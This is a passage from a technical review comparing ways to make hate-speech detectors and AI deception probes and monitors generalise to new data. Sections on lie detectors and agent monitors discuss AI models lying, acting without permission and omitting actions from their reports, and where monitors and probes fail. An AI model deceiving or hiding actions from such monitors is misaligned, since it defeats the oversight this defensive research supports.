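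The wrong remedy could hide the fault instead of repairing it. If the two departments' labels follow different definitions and the company adds the finance transcripts to the training data, the monitor may learn to recognise the department and apply that department's definition. It would then do well on held-back transcripts from both departments, but the company would have no way of knowing which definition the monitor would apply in a third.

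## Choosing training data that improves transfer

A developer who knows why a detector failed can often choose better training data for it. The options include pooling many datasets, writing examples that fool the current detector, editing examples in pairs, varying their style, and labelling a few cases from the new setting. The useful comparison between them is how much each improves the detector's score on data it has not seen. In-distribution scores are a poor guide to this, because an option can lower them while raising scores on new data.

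### Pooling datasets

*Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) combined 13 datasets of English tweets and fine-tuned four models about the size of BERT on them. Macro-F1, averaged over the datasets' test sets, was 0.68 to 0.71 for models trained on the full pool and 0.57 to 0.61 for models trained on the best single dataset. This comparison doesn't measure transfer, because the pool included training tweets from every dataset used for testing.

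Only one of their test sets was new to all the models. It has 171 tweets about women's rights and homophobia from two days in 2022, and 20 of them are hateful. These are the macro-F1 scores on it:

| Model | Best single dataset | Balanced sample of the pool, same size | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 0.586 | 0.692 | 0.610 |
| TimeLMs | 0.593 | 0.706 | 0.637 |
| RoBERTa | 0.538 | 0.783 | 0.562 |
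| BERT | 0.507 | 0.609 | 0.507 |

Models trained on the full pool scored only 0 to 4 points higher than models trained on the best single dataset. A detector that flagged nothing would score 0.47, so BERT learned little useful here from either training set. Training on the small sample added 10 to 25 points, although for two of the models it had only 1,146 tweets, a fiftieth of the pool.

The sample's results are not clear evidence that variety matters more than volume, because half of its tweets were hateful, against 29% of the full pool, and a detector trained on more hate tends to flag more. Lowering the threshold of the full-pool models might have had a similar effect. Recall was also measured on only 20 hateful tweets, so its margin of error is about 20 points. Tonneau and colleagues provide some support for variety, as they found that covering the right targets went with better results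 on real tweets and having more posts did not.

#### A language model trained on 36 datasets

In a larger experiment, described in *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets. They kept each dataset's labels and turned every example into a question, such as whether a text should be classified as hateful. Each question names the category, so the labels don't contradict each other when a tweet is offensive in one dataset and not hateful in another.

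They tested the model on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. For each of the nine, they also trained a version without that dataset's training data. Most of the scores are macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average score was 50.4 before training, 56.4 after training without the test dataset, and 70.3 after training with it included. Training on the pooled datasets therefore raised the average by about 20 points, but by only 6 when the test dataset was left out.

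Labels from the test dataset improved performance much more than labels from other datasets. Models trained only on the test dataset's training data averaged 68.0, and adding the rest of the pool raised this by 2.3 points. A collection of public datasets is therefore unlikely to replace labels that a developer could collect from the new setting.

The average covers many kinds of task, including rewriting toxic text politely. The first five rows below are closest to what a monitor does, since they ask whether a text is abusive at all. The last three rows ask about the target of the abuse:

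| Task | Before training | Test dataset left out | Test dataset included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny (AMI18) | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| Sexism (EDOS) | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 |
| Offensive tweets (OffensEval) | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| Hateful or offensive posts (HASOC) | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 |
| Hate against women and immigrants (HatEval) | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| Target (HASOC) | 63.4 | 44.0 | 52.8 |
| Target (OffensEval) | 72.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
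| Target (HatEval, average of two subtasks) | 33.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 |

On the first five tasks, the average rose from 67.4 to 73.2 with the test dataset left out, and to 78.2 with it included. Pooling therefore kept about half of its benefit on the basic question of whether a text is abusive, even without the test dataset. GPT-5 mini, prompted without any training on these datasets, averaged 74.6 on the same five tasks, so using a stronger model helped about as much as pooling 35 datasets.

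When the test dataset was left out of training, performance on six of the 17 tasks was worse than before training: the last five in the table and the task of rewriting toxic text. Edman and colleagues suggest that the three target tasks suffered because the datasets were labelled or collected differently. About half of HatEval's training examples are targeted, compared with 85% to 88% in the other two datasets.

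That explanation fits HatEval, where training on the dataset's own labels raised the score from 29.3 to 80.0. It fits HASOC and OffensEval less well. On their target tasks, even models trained only on the same dataset scored about 11 points below the untrained model, and labels from other datasets can't explain that drop. More likely, the models learned to predict the most common label too often, which macro-F1 penalises heavily.

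More training in one language can also hurt performance in others. The model trained on the full English pool did worse than the untrained one at classifying hate in other languages. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset roughly matched the untrained model at classification and generally beat it on the HateCheck sentences.

#### Why pooling did less for lie detectors

Training on several kinds of lie together barely improved Hopkins and colleagues' lie detectors on new kinds. The most important difference from Edman and colleagues' experiment is probably that the lie detectors had to recognise a kind of lie that was missing from training altogether. When Edman and colleagues left out AMI18's misogynous tweets, the training pool still contained EDOS and HatEval, which also cover hate against women.

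Examples of abuse also have more wording in common than examples of AI misbehaviour do. The same slurs and insults appear in many datasets, so a detector can reuse what it learned from one on another. A poor chess move and a false claim about a product recall share no such vocabulary.

The experiments also differed in scale. The lie detectors were trained on about 5,000 examples from six of 12 settings, while the hate detector was trained on more than 100 times as many examples from 35 datasets. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes, which were trained on 28 families of false statements, transferred better than most earlier probes, so broader training data may help with lies too. But those probes also differed from Hopkins and colleagues' detectors in their inputs and in the lies they had to detect.

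An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by removing every dataset about one target, such as women, from the hate speech pool. If pooling then stopped helping, the contrast with lie detectors would be due mostly to how much was held out for testing.

### Writing examples that fool the detector

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) collected training data that targeted a detector's mistakes, whereas public datasets contain whatever their creators happened to collect. They first trained RoBERTa on 469,000 posts from 11 public datasets, then paid 20 trained annotators to write posts that it would misclassify. They retrained the detector on the new posts and repeated the process, for four rounds of about 10,000 posts each.

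In the first round, annotators relied on their own creativity. In the second, they received a list of known weaknesses to exploit. From then on, they also edited half the posts just enough to reverse the label, for example by changing "black people" to "the local council". In the third and fourth rounds, they took ideas from real hateful posts online, and in the fourth each annotator focused on one target group.

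The share of posts that fooled the current detector fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. The detector probably improved by more than this, because the annotators were also getting better at fooling it. Subtle hate remained difficult to detect. In the last round, 44.5% of posts expressing veiled animosity fooled the detector, compared with 18.3% of threats.

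A fairer comparison keeps the test fixed. None of the following detectors had trained on fourth-round posts, so their macro-F1 on that round's test set shows what each addition contributed:

| Training data | Macro-F1 on fourth-round posts |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | 0.609 |
| Public datasets and round 1 | 0.609 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1 and 2 | 0.748 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1 to 3 | 0.760 |
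| Round 2 only | 0.749 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the second round. Its 8,000 training posts worked as well alone as they did combined with the first round and all the public datasets. Simply asking people to fool the detector, as in the first round, added nothing on this test.

However, the fourth-round test resembles the second-round training data. Both come from the same project, use the same definition of hate, and are half made up of edited posts. About half of the test posts came from annotators whose work was not in that round's training data, a precaution Vidgen and colleagues took after scores dropped substantially on new annotators' posts. The rest of the set-up was the same.

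Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the detector trained on the public datasets to 95% for the final detector. That test is not fully independent either, because the weaknesses that annotators exploited in the second round are similar to those that HateCheck is designed to expose. Vidgen and colleagues point out this risk, and found 21 posts that matched HateCheck sentences apart from capitals and punctuation.

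Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, trained BERT on part of this dataset and tested it on real tweets from HatEval, which are a harder test. Macro-F1 was 0.63 with the original posts and 0.66 when edited posts replaced half of them. Both scores are far below 0.95 but higher than the 0.525 that Qwen3-4B reached on nearly the same tweets after training on 35 other datasets. The two studies used different models and methods, so this is only suggestive evidence that deliberately difficult examples help more than a large collection of naturally occurring ones.

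### Editing examples in pairs

A counterfactual is a post edited as little as possible to reverse its label. For example, "Females should not commentate on sport" becomes "AI should not commentate on sport". The two sentences share almost every word, so a detector trained on both can't use "commentate" or "sport" to tell them apart. Such pairs would remove the strong association between "sport" and abuse in Waseem and Hovy's dataset.

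Sen and colleagues replaced part of the training data with counterfactuals, keeping its total size the same. BERT's macro-F1 for sexism fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on the original dataset but rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on a new one. For hate speech, it fell from 0.98 to 0.93 on the original dataset but rose from 0.63 to 0.66 on HatEval, a new dataset. A developer who looked only at scores on the original datasets would have rejected the counterfactuals in both cases.

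#### More false alarms about harmless posts

The pairs have a side effect. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested similar detectors on new posts that mention women or other groups, some hateful and some harmless, and on HateCheck. The last column estimates AUROC from recall and the false positive rate, by assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width:

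| Test posts | Training data | Recall | False positive rate | Macro-F1 | AUROC (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, with gendered words | original | 36% | 16% | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Sexism, with gendered words | with pairs | 67% | 37% | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Hate, with identity terms | original | 56% | 36% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Hate, with identity terms | with pairs | 76% | 43% | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| HateCheck, women only | original | 43% | 32% | 0.49 | 0.58 |
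| HateCheck, women only | with pairs | 59% | 49% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| HateCheck, all groups | original | 65% | 24% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| HateCheck, all groups | with pairs | 87% | 8% | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Training on the pairs mostly made the sexism detector flag more posts, both sexist and non-sexist. Its ranking improved slightly on real posts and not at all on HateCheck, so lowering the threshold would have achieved much of the same effect. The hate speech detector's ranking did improve, particularly on HateCheck, but its training data came from Vidgen and colleagues' project, whose edited posts resemble HateCheck's sentences.

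The kind of edit explains much of the difference. In 79% of the sexism counterfactuals, the editor changed a gendered word, as in the example about commentators. The sexist version mentions women and the harmless one does not, so the detector can learn to treat any mention of women as sexist. It will then flag women who describe their own experience of sexism. Only 23% of the hate speech edits changed an identity term, and 55% changed a word that expresses an emotion or judgement.

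Detectors trained only on edits to gendered or identity words generally had the highest false positive rates. Mixing these edits with others, such as adding a negation, reduced false positives without lowering F1. The safest set of training pairs therefore includes some that keep the mention of the group but change what the sentence says about it.

Developers of AI monitors can follow the same rule. If a monitor mistakes access errors for unauthorised actions, they can keep the error in the transcript and change only whether the user had allowed the agent's next step. Removing the error along with the misbehaviour would strengthen the monitor's reliance on errors as a sign of misbehaviour.

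#### Having a language model do the editing

Editing by hand is slow. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human counterfactuals with those from three language models by training detectors on them and testing the detectors on several datasets they had not seen. For hate speech, human edits helped most, and ChatGPT's helped almost as much. For sexism, a mixture of human and automatic edits did best. Edits from two older systems, Polyjuice and Flan-T5, did poorly because many of them failed to reverse the label. For example, Polyjuice changed "female engineering teachers" to "female managers teachers" in a sexist sentence, which stayed sexist but was labelled harmless in the training data.

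The language models in that study are old, and current ones probably make better edits. Someone still needs to check a sample of the labels, because a wrong label on one half of a pair teaches the detector the opposite of what the developer intended.

Language models can also write whole posts. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* used about 364,000 synthetic posts in which each target appeared equally often with each kind of expression, and reported better results on unfamiliar expressions with no loss on familiar data. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write hate speech about 34 identity groups in the voices of varied personas, and reported a substantial improvement across datasets.

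Web posts labelled by language models may help weak detectors most. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) used several language models to label such posts, then added the posts to the training data. This raised F1 by 10.6% for a model with 1 billion parameters but by only 0.6% for one with 14 billion. The larger model may have had little left to learn from the extra labels.

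### Training data for deception probes

On-policy data are not enough to make a lie detector transfer, since Hopkins and colleagues' detectors were trained on such data and still failed on new kinds of lie. On-policy data may still be necessary, because FAR.AI's probes trained on other models' answers raised many false alarms. A developer should therefore treat the source of the examples and the range of behaviours they cover as separate requirements.

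*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) added examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to a standard training set and compared seven types of probe. Changing the kinds of lie in the training data substantially changed which deception the probes could detect, while more complex probes outperformed linear ones only in some cases.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* goes further and argues for a separate probe for each kind of deception. The study attributes 70% of a probe's performance to the instructions the model received when producing the training examples. Targeting specific kinds, such as concealment or lying under pressure, improved accuracy by 20% on average across ten scenarios. This helps when the developer knows which kinds to expect, but it doesn't solve the problem of detecting unknown kinds.

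#### Varying the style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether probes fail because their training examples all sound alike. Kumar told four sizes of Gemma 3 to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and trained probes to tell the two apart. On other examples in the same neutral style, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.998.

Paper Notes' summary of the paper (2026) describes the rest of the design. Kumar created versions of the test in eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. He then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. These are the mean AUROCs:

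| Training data | Test styles | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral style only | all eight | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral and four styles | the other four | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The larger model's probe went from chance to near-perfect performance, so the model's activations contained the information that the first probe had missed. The two rows use different sets of styles, but that is unlikely to explain gains of 0.22 and 0.50.

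The probe had never seen the four test styles, but Kumar chose them from the same list as the four training styles, and all eight are conspicuous ways of speaking. Learning to ignore pirate speech may therefore have helped the probe ignore Shakespearean speech. The result shows that a probe can generalise from some changes of style to others when the developer knows that style will change. It doesn't show that the probe would cope with longer transcripts, a new tool or another difference the developer hadn't planned for.

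It also does not show transfer to new kinds of deception. In the same study, probes failed to transfer between false answers to factual questions, deceptive roleplay and lies under pressure, and choosing a better layer did not solve the problem. Even within the factual questions, 29% to 41% of the examples labelled as deceptive may not have been lies, because the models sometimes answered correctly despite being instructed to deceive. The probes still separated these examples from the ones labelled as honest almost perfectly, which suggests that they had learned to detect the instruction rather than the deception.

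### Labelling a few cases from the new setting

When data from the new setting exist, a developer can label a few hundred cases and continue training on them, but this can worsen performance on the old setting.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to separate the effect of changing datasets from the effect of changing languages. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID's English tweets and tested it on MLMA, a dataset in English, French and Arabic. Macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID and 0.431 on MLMA's English tweets. They attribute the whole fall of 0.364 to the dataset, since the language was the same. Compared with MLMA's English tweets, macro-F1 was 0.065 lower in French and 0.177 lower in Arabic, and they attribute these differences to language. They conclude that the dataset matters far more than the language.

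Prevalence complicates this conclusion. About a third of OLID's tweets are offensive, against 73% to 88% of MLMA's under the mapping of labels that Ren and colleagues chose. The detector's recall on OLID was 67.9%, and its macro-F1 implies a false positive rate of about 10%. From these two rates we can calculate what it would have scored on MLMA if it had worked exactly as well there:

| MLMA tweets | Share offensive | Macro-F1 with unchanged error rates | Macro-F1 measured | Macro-F1 after 500 new labels | Macro-F1 if everything is flagged |
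|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88% | 0.61 | 0.431 | 0.510 | 0.47 |
| French | 80% | 0.68 | 0.366 | 0.608 | 0.44 |
| Arabic | 73% | 0.72 | 0.254 | 0.684 | 0.42 |

On this estimate, prevalence explains about half of the fall in English, leaving a loss of 0.18 unexplained. The corresponding loss is 0.32 in French and 0.47 in Arabic. Changing languages would then account for about 0.14 of the loss in French and 0.29 in Arabic, so for Arabic the change of language would matter more than the change of dataset. The labelling may also differ between the three languages, and the study cannot separate the effect of labelling from that of language.

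The 500 labels helped a lot in French and Arabic. In English, the final score was only 4 points above what a detector would get by flagging everything. With 50 or 200 English labels, some detectors gave every tweet the more common label.

#### What the new labels cost

After training on 500 MLMA tweets in one language, the detector's macro-F1 on OLID fell by 36 points when the tweets were in English, 27 when they were in French and 14 when they were in Arabic. The size of the drop was also unpredictable, as three runs with different English samples scored 0.686, 0.371 and 0.248 on OLID. The lowest score is close to what flagging everything would give. A higher threshold for flagging might have recovered some of the loss, but Ren and colleagues report only macro-F1, which isn't enough to tell.

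Mixing old and new data avoids most of this loss. Three approaches each lowered the OLID score by only 3 to 4 points: combining all the data, sampling the languages more evenly, and training on MLMA with some OLID tweets added (30% as many as the MLMA tweets). Their MLMA scores were similar to those from 500 labels, at 0.51 to 0.54 in English, 0.56 to 0.64 in French and 0.65 to 0.68 in Arabic.

The mixed training used about 6,500 MLMA tweets, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixing works as well with 500. Trying it takes little work, since the old labelled data already exist. A developer should also choose new examples with a reasonable balance of harmful and harmless cases, and test the updated detector on data from the old setting before deploying it.

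### The remedies compared

The gains below come from different measures and tests, so their sizes are not directly comparable. In the last two rows, the detector trained on labels from the new setting, so only the individual test cases were new to it.

| Remedy | Gain on unseen data | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling 35 hate speech datasets (Edman and colleagues) | 6 points on average over 17 tasks | Related datasets stayed in training; six tasks got worse |
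| Small balanced sample of many datasets (Antypas and Camacho-Collados) | 10 to 25 points of macro-F1 over the best single dataset | Only 20 hateful test tweets; class balance changed too |
| Combining kinds of lie (Hopkins and colleagues) | Almost none | The test used kinds of lie absent from training |
| Posts written to fool the detector (Vidgen and colleagues) | 15 points of macro-F1 on later posts; 35 points of accuracy on HateCheck | Both tests resemble the training data; needs trained annotators |
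| Counterfactual pairs (Sen and colleagues) | 3 points of macro-F1 for hate speech, 10 for sexism | More false alarms on harmless posts that mention a group, unless the edits vary |
| Varied styles for deception probes (Kumar) | 0.22 to 0.50 of AUROC | Test styles came from the same list; no evidence for new kinds of deception |
| 500 labels from the new setting (Ren and colleagues) | 8 to 43 points of macro-F1 | Lost 14 to 36 points on the old setting |
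| New labels mixed with old data (Ren and colleagues) | 8 to 43 points of macro-F1 | Lost 3 to 4 points on the old setting; used about 6,500 new labels |

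## Choosing the detector and the training method

A developer can use the same labelled examples to fine-tune a small or large language model, train a probe, or just test a prompted detector. The choice affects how well the detector works on new data, but published comparisons of prompted and fine-tuned detectors seem to contradict each other.

### Prompted against fine-tuned detectors

Two studies disagree on whether fine-tuning or prompting produces the better detector. In all twelve samples of random tweets that Tonneau and colleagues tested, the best fine-tuned detector had a higher average precision than either of two prompted models with 8 billion parameters. Hopkins and colleagues found that on unfamiliar lies, a prompted model with 235 billion parameters was nearly perfect, while their fine-tuned Gemma models hardly improved on a prompt alone. The studies differ in model size, prevalence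 and the definition in the prompt, and any of these might explain the disagreement.

Size clearly matters for detecting lies, since the smaller prompted models were near chance. But each model judged its own lies, so a high score can also mean that the lies were easy to spot. *Did you lie?* tested four kinds of detector on instructed lies from 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four, including two probes that use no judge, did better on lies from more capable models. Some of the large model's advantage may therefore come from its lies being easier to spot, and not from better judgement.

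Hate speech allows a cleaner test, because every model can judge the same posts. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) prompted eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and fine-tuned base versions of them on one dataset at a time. Over 12 pairs of different training and test datasets, the prompted models' AUROC averaged 0.67 at 1 billion parameters and 0.73 to 0.78 at larger sizes. The fine-tuned versions averaged 0.79 to 0.88, and each beat its prompted counterpart, so fine-tuning was the better method for hate speech even at 27 billion parameters.

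Two detectors that score the same tweets face the same prevalence, but low prevalence can widen the gap between them if one gives only a few distinct scores. The prompted models in the Twitter study had only four possible scores. Suppose that 0.4% of tweets are hateful and that a detector has 80% recall at a false positive rate of 5%. If its scores for hateful and other tweets follow bell curves of equal width, its average precision is about 34%. If it answers only yes or no, with the same recall and false positive rate, its average precision is about 5%. At HateCheck's prevalence of 69%, restricting the detector to yes or no lowers its average precision only from 98% to 91%.

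The English results fit this pattern. The prompted Llama 3.1 scored higher than the best public fine-tuned detector on HateCheck (88.5% against 82.2%), about the same on academic datasets (38.8% against 38.2%) and lower on random tweets (4.6% against 9.0%). Coarse scores may explain much of that reversal, but they don't explain why Perspective beat both in all three comparisons. A developer can avoid coarse scores by using the probability that the model assigns to "yes", as Girón and colleagues did.

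### The wording of the definition

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, measured how much the definition in a prompt matters. They broke 20 definitions, most of them from research papers, into 14 elements, such as the target, the attributes under attack and whether hate can be implicit. They then assembled 17 definitions from these elements, keeping the wording of each element constant. Three models judged 3,901 texts from each of three sources, with 68% of the texts hateful in every case. These are the macro-F1 scores:

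| Model | Test texts | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best assembled definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | HateCheck | 0.848 | 0.767 | 0.801 |
| Llama 3 8B | Vidgen and colleagues' posts | 0.721 | 0.739 | 0.742 |
| Llama 3 8B | Real social media posts | 0.759 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| Mistral 7B | HateCheck | 0.786 | 0.751 | 0.817 |
| Mistral 7B | Vidgen and colleagues' posts | 0.561 | 0.538 | 0.622 |
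| Mistral 7B | Real social media posts | 0.791 | 0.771 | 0.782 |
| Flan-T5-XL | HateCheck | 0.722 | 0.760 | 0.763 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Vidgen and colleagues' posts | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.642 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Real social media posts | 0.742 | 0.748 | 0.755 |

In five of the nine cases, the definition behind a dataset's labels worked worse on that dataset than no definition. The scores in the last column are biased upward, because each is for the best of 17 definitions, chosen using the test texts themselves. Even so, three of them are lower than the scores in the "no definition" column. Melis and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 may have scored high on HateCheck without a definition because it had seen the dataset in training.

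Individual prompt elements had more predictable effects. Mistral wrongly flagged as hateful 34.8% of the harmless HateCheck sentences that resemble hate. Adding to the prompt that attacks on someone's personality or opinions are not hate speech reduced this to 23.3%, but the model then missed more hate with disguised spellings. An exception in a monitor's prompt can likewise remove a known type of false alarm, but the developer should check whether it also removes correct detections.

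The definition does not resolve the conflict either. It mostly changed results by a few points, sometimes improving them and sometimes making them worse. In the lie experiments, a prompt that asked about "the AI" without defining lying did better than one that defined lying and asked the model about itself, but the two prompts also differed in the form of the answer.

As with pooling, what the training data covered is a better explanation. Girón and colleagues' fine-tuned models were trained on hate against many of the groups in the new datasets, but the lie detectors' training data had no examples of the kinds of lie in their test. Fine-tuning seems worthwhile when the training data contain the behaviour and only its source is new, while a strong prompted model is safer when the behaviour itself is new. Nobody has tested this directly by fine-tuning and prompting the same large model on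 both kinds of change.

### Larger embedding models

A developer who does fine-tune has to choose a starting model. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, and its training pulls the lists of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, fine-tuned four such models to detect hate without explicit slurs. The training data were tweets from US extremist groups, in the Implicit Hate Corpus. The table compares two of these models with general language models and with the best earlier results, which came mostly from versions of BERT. The scores are macro-F1:

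| Detector | Same dataset | SBIC (social media posts) | Vidgen and colleagues' posts | ToxiGen (machine-written statements) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 0.806 | 0.679 | 0.631 | 0.645 |
| Jasper, 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.817 | 0.737 | 0.639 | 0.808 |
| NV-Embed, 7 billion, fine-tuned | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.726 | 0.848 |
| NV-Embed, weights frozen | 0.798 | 0.727 | 0.656 | 0.766 |
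| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.784 | 0.601 | 0.542 | 0.634 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.770 | 0.640 | 0.567 | 0.714 |

On the dataset used for training, the best embedding model, Jasper, improved on earlier work by 1 point. On the three other datasets, NV-Embed improved on earlier work by 9 to 20 points and beat Jasper each time, so a developer choosing by the in-distribution score would have picked the worse model for new data. Freezing NV-Embed and training only a small classifier on its output lowered the score by 1 point on the training dataset but by 4 to 8 points on the others, so the in-distribution score also understates how much this shortcut hurts performance on new data.

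NV-Embed is slightly smaller than the two 8-billion-parameter models below it in the table, so size cannot explain its lead over them. It started as Mistral 7B, a general language model, and its extra training as an embedding model probably helped. But the general models were fine-tuned with different settings, and Girón and colleagues got good transfer from similar models, so the weak results in the last two rows may be partly due to those settings.

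The gains also depend on the training data. With SBIC as the training dataset instead, fine-tuned NV-Embed was still the best across datasets, but the improvements were less consistent. On SBIC itself, it scored 0.870, below an earlier system's 0.889. A more complicated approach, which added generated background information and emotion scores to a BERT-type model, raised macro-F1 on the extremist tweets by less than 1 point.

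### Breaking the definition into questions

Instead of asking a model whether a post is hate speech, Girón and colleagues ask ten narrower questions and let a small classifier combine the answers:

1. A language model receives the post and one question, with a short explanation and a few worked examples. The questions ask whether the post targets a protected group, is derogatory, contains a slur, dehumanises, blames the group for social problems, calls for exclusion, wishes harm, incites violence, endorses the hateful message rather than quoting it, and would feel like an attack to members of the group.
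2. The model writes a brief justification and answers yes or no. It answers each question in a separate call, so one answer can't influence another, and no prompt asks for the final label.
3. If the model refuses or gives no clear answer, the program compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word and takes the higher.
4. The ten answers become ten ones and zeros, which allow 1,024 combinations.
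5. A decision tree, trained on labelled posts, turns the combination into a score. It asks about one answer at a time until it reaches a final group, or leaf. Each leaf must hold at least 1% of the training data.

A post that quotes a slur to condemn it might get a "yes" for mentioning a protected group and for containing a slur, but a "no" for endorsing the slur. A decision tree can learn that this combination is usually harmless, and a moderator can read the path that led to the decision.

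Girón and colleagues trained on three datasets in turn: Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain and posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They tested on all three, on a small dataset called ETHOS and on HateCheck. These averages come from their published AUROCs:

| Model | Same dataset, checklist | Same dataset, fine-tuned | Other datasets, direct prompt | Other datasets, checklist | Other datasets, fine-tuned |
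|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.688 | 0.911 | 0.668 | 0.637 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.823 | 0.923 | 0.743 | 0.851 | 0.840 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.841 | 0.917 | 0.756 | 0.855 | 0.877 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.851 | 0.926 | 0.775 | 0.875 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.787 | 0.925 | 0.735 | 0.767 | 0.859 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.860 | 0.926 | 0.784 | 0.868 | 0.876 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.869 | 0.923 | 0.782 | 0.887 | 0.792 |
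| Gemma 3 27B | 0.861 | 0.926 | 0.773 | 0.866 | 0.872 |

Within a dataset, the checklist lowered scores by 5 to 10 points for six of the models and by more for the other two. Across datasets, it beat a direct prompt by 8 to 11 points for the same six. But the direct prompt used no worked examples or labelled data, so we can't attribute the whole gain to splitting up the question.

The checklist had a higher average AUROC on other datasets than fine-tuning in only 8 of the 24 combinations of model and training dataset, although Girón and colleagues say that it consistently generalises better. Their claim rests largely on relative AUROC, which is the score on another dataset divided by the score on the training dataset. A detector can have a high ratio because it scores badly on its training dataset. The highest average ratio in their results, 194%, came from a fine-tuned DeBERTa model whose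 AUROC was 0.149 on its training dataset and 0.288 on the others.

The checklist seems to protect against the worst failures. Mistral 24B, fine-tuned on HateXplain, had an AUROC of 0.924 on that dataset and 0.524 on HateCheck. With the checklist, the same model scored 0.947 on HateCheck. For the six models that handled the questions well, the checklist's average on other datasets stayed between 0.84 and 0.90, whatever the training dataset, while the averages for fine-tuning ranged from 0.66 to 0.91.

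Developers could write a similar checklist for an AI agent, asking whether the agent took an action, whether the user had allowed it and whether the agent left it out of its report. EleutherAI's lie detector improved when the team split its judge's task into steps, but the team measured this on a dataset it had used repeatedly during development. A checklist can miss a new kind of misbehaviour if none of its questions covers it, because the tree can't separate two cases with the same answers.

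### Methods that remove differences between datasets

Another approach is to make old and new data look alike to the detector. Fomin tried several versions of this on probes for malicious prompts, with little success, but excluded the held-out dataset entirely from training. Unsupervised domain adaptation instead trains the detector on both labelled old data and unlabelled new data.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Cross-corpora Abusive Language Detection* (Bose, Illina and Fohr, 2021) tested four such methods on all six transfers between Waseem and Hovy's tweets, Davidson and colleagues' tweets and HatEval. Two rely on pivots, words that appear often in both datasets and predict the labels in the old one. The other two use adversarial training, as Fomin did, to make the datasets indistinguishable to the detector. The baseline was HateBERT, the version of BERT trained on Reddit comments.

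| Method | Average macro-F1 on the new dataset |
|---|---|
| HateBERT, no adaptation | 0.612 |
| HateBERT, first trained to fill in missing words in the new tweets | 0.629 |
| PERL (pivots) | 0.568 |
| PBLM (pivots) | 0.540 |
| HATN (adversarial) | 0.514 |
| AAD (adversarial) | 0.498 |

All four adaptation methods did worse than no adaptation, but the comparison was initially unfair because none of them started from HateBERT. When Bose and colleagues started PERL from HateBERT and trained all its layers, its average rose to 0.608, which closed most of the gap.

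Pivots fail when a word indicates abuse in one dataset but not in the other. In the transfer from Waseem and Hovy's tweets to Davidson and colleagues', only 18.8% of pivots were clearly and consistently associated with the same class in both datasets. The highest share was 51.4%, in the transfer from HatEval to Davidson and colleagues' tweets, because many of those pivots were swear words.

Adversarial methods have a more basic problem when the share of abuse differs between datasets. In this experiment, about 27% of Waseem and Hovy's tweets were abusive, against 83% of Davidson and colleagues'. If the two sets look identical to the detector, it must flag the same share of each. A detector that labels Waseem and Hovy's tweets correctly would therefore flag only 27% of Davidson and colleagues', so it could catch at most a third of the abuse there and its macro-F1 could not exceed 0.43. The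 two adversarial methods scored 0.280 and 0.356 on this transfer, against 0.601 without adaptation.

The same argument applies even more strongly to AI monitors. Suppose that half the training transcripts are deceptive, but only 1 in 100,000 real transcripts is. A monitor that aligned the two sets completely would flag half of all real traffic.

Training on the missing-word task avoids this problem because it doesn't force the datasets to match. But its average gain of 1.7 points came entirely from gains of 7 and 4 points on the two transfers to Davidson and colleagues' tweets. The changes on the other four transfers roughly cancelled out.

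#### Adaptation within one dataset

Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups*, had more success. They kept the labelling rules constant by using only HateXplain, and moved between hate based on race, religion and sexual orientation. Their small neural network learned from labelled posts about one group and unlabelled posts about another. The third group contributed nothing, so it shows how each method works on a group that nobody prepared for. These are average macro-F1 scores over three classes (normal, offensive and hateful):

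| Method | Group with unlabelled posts | Group with no posts |
|---|---|---|
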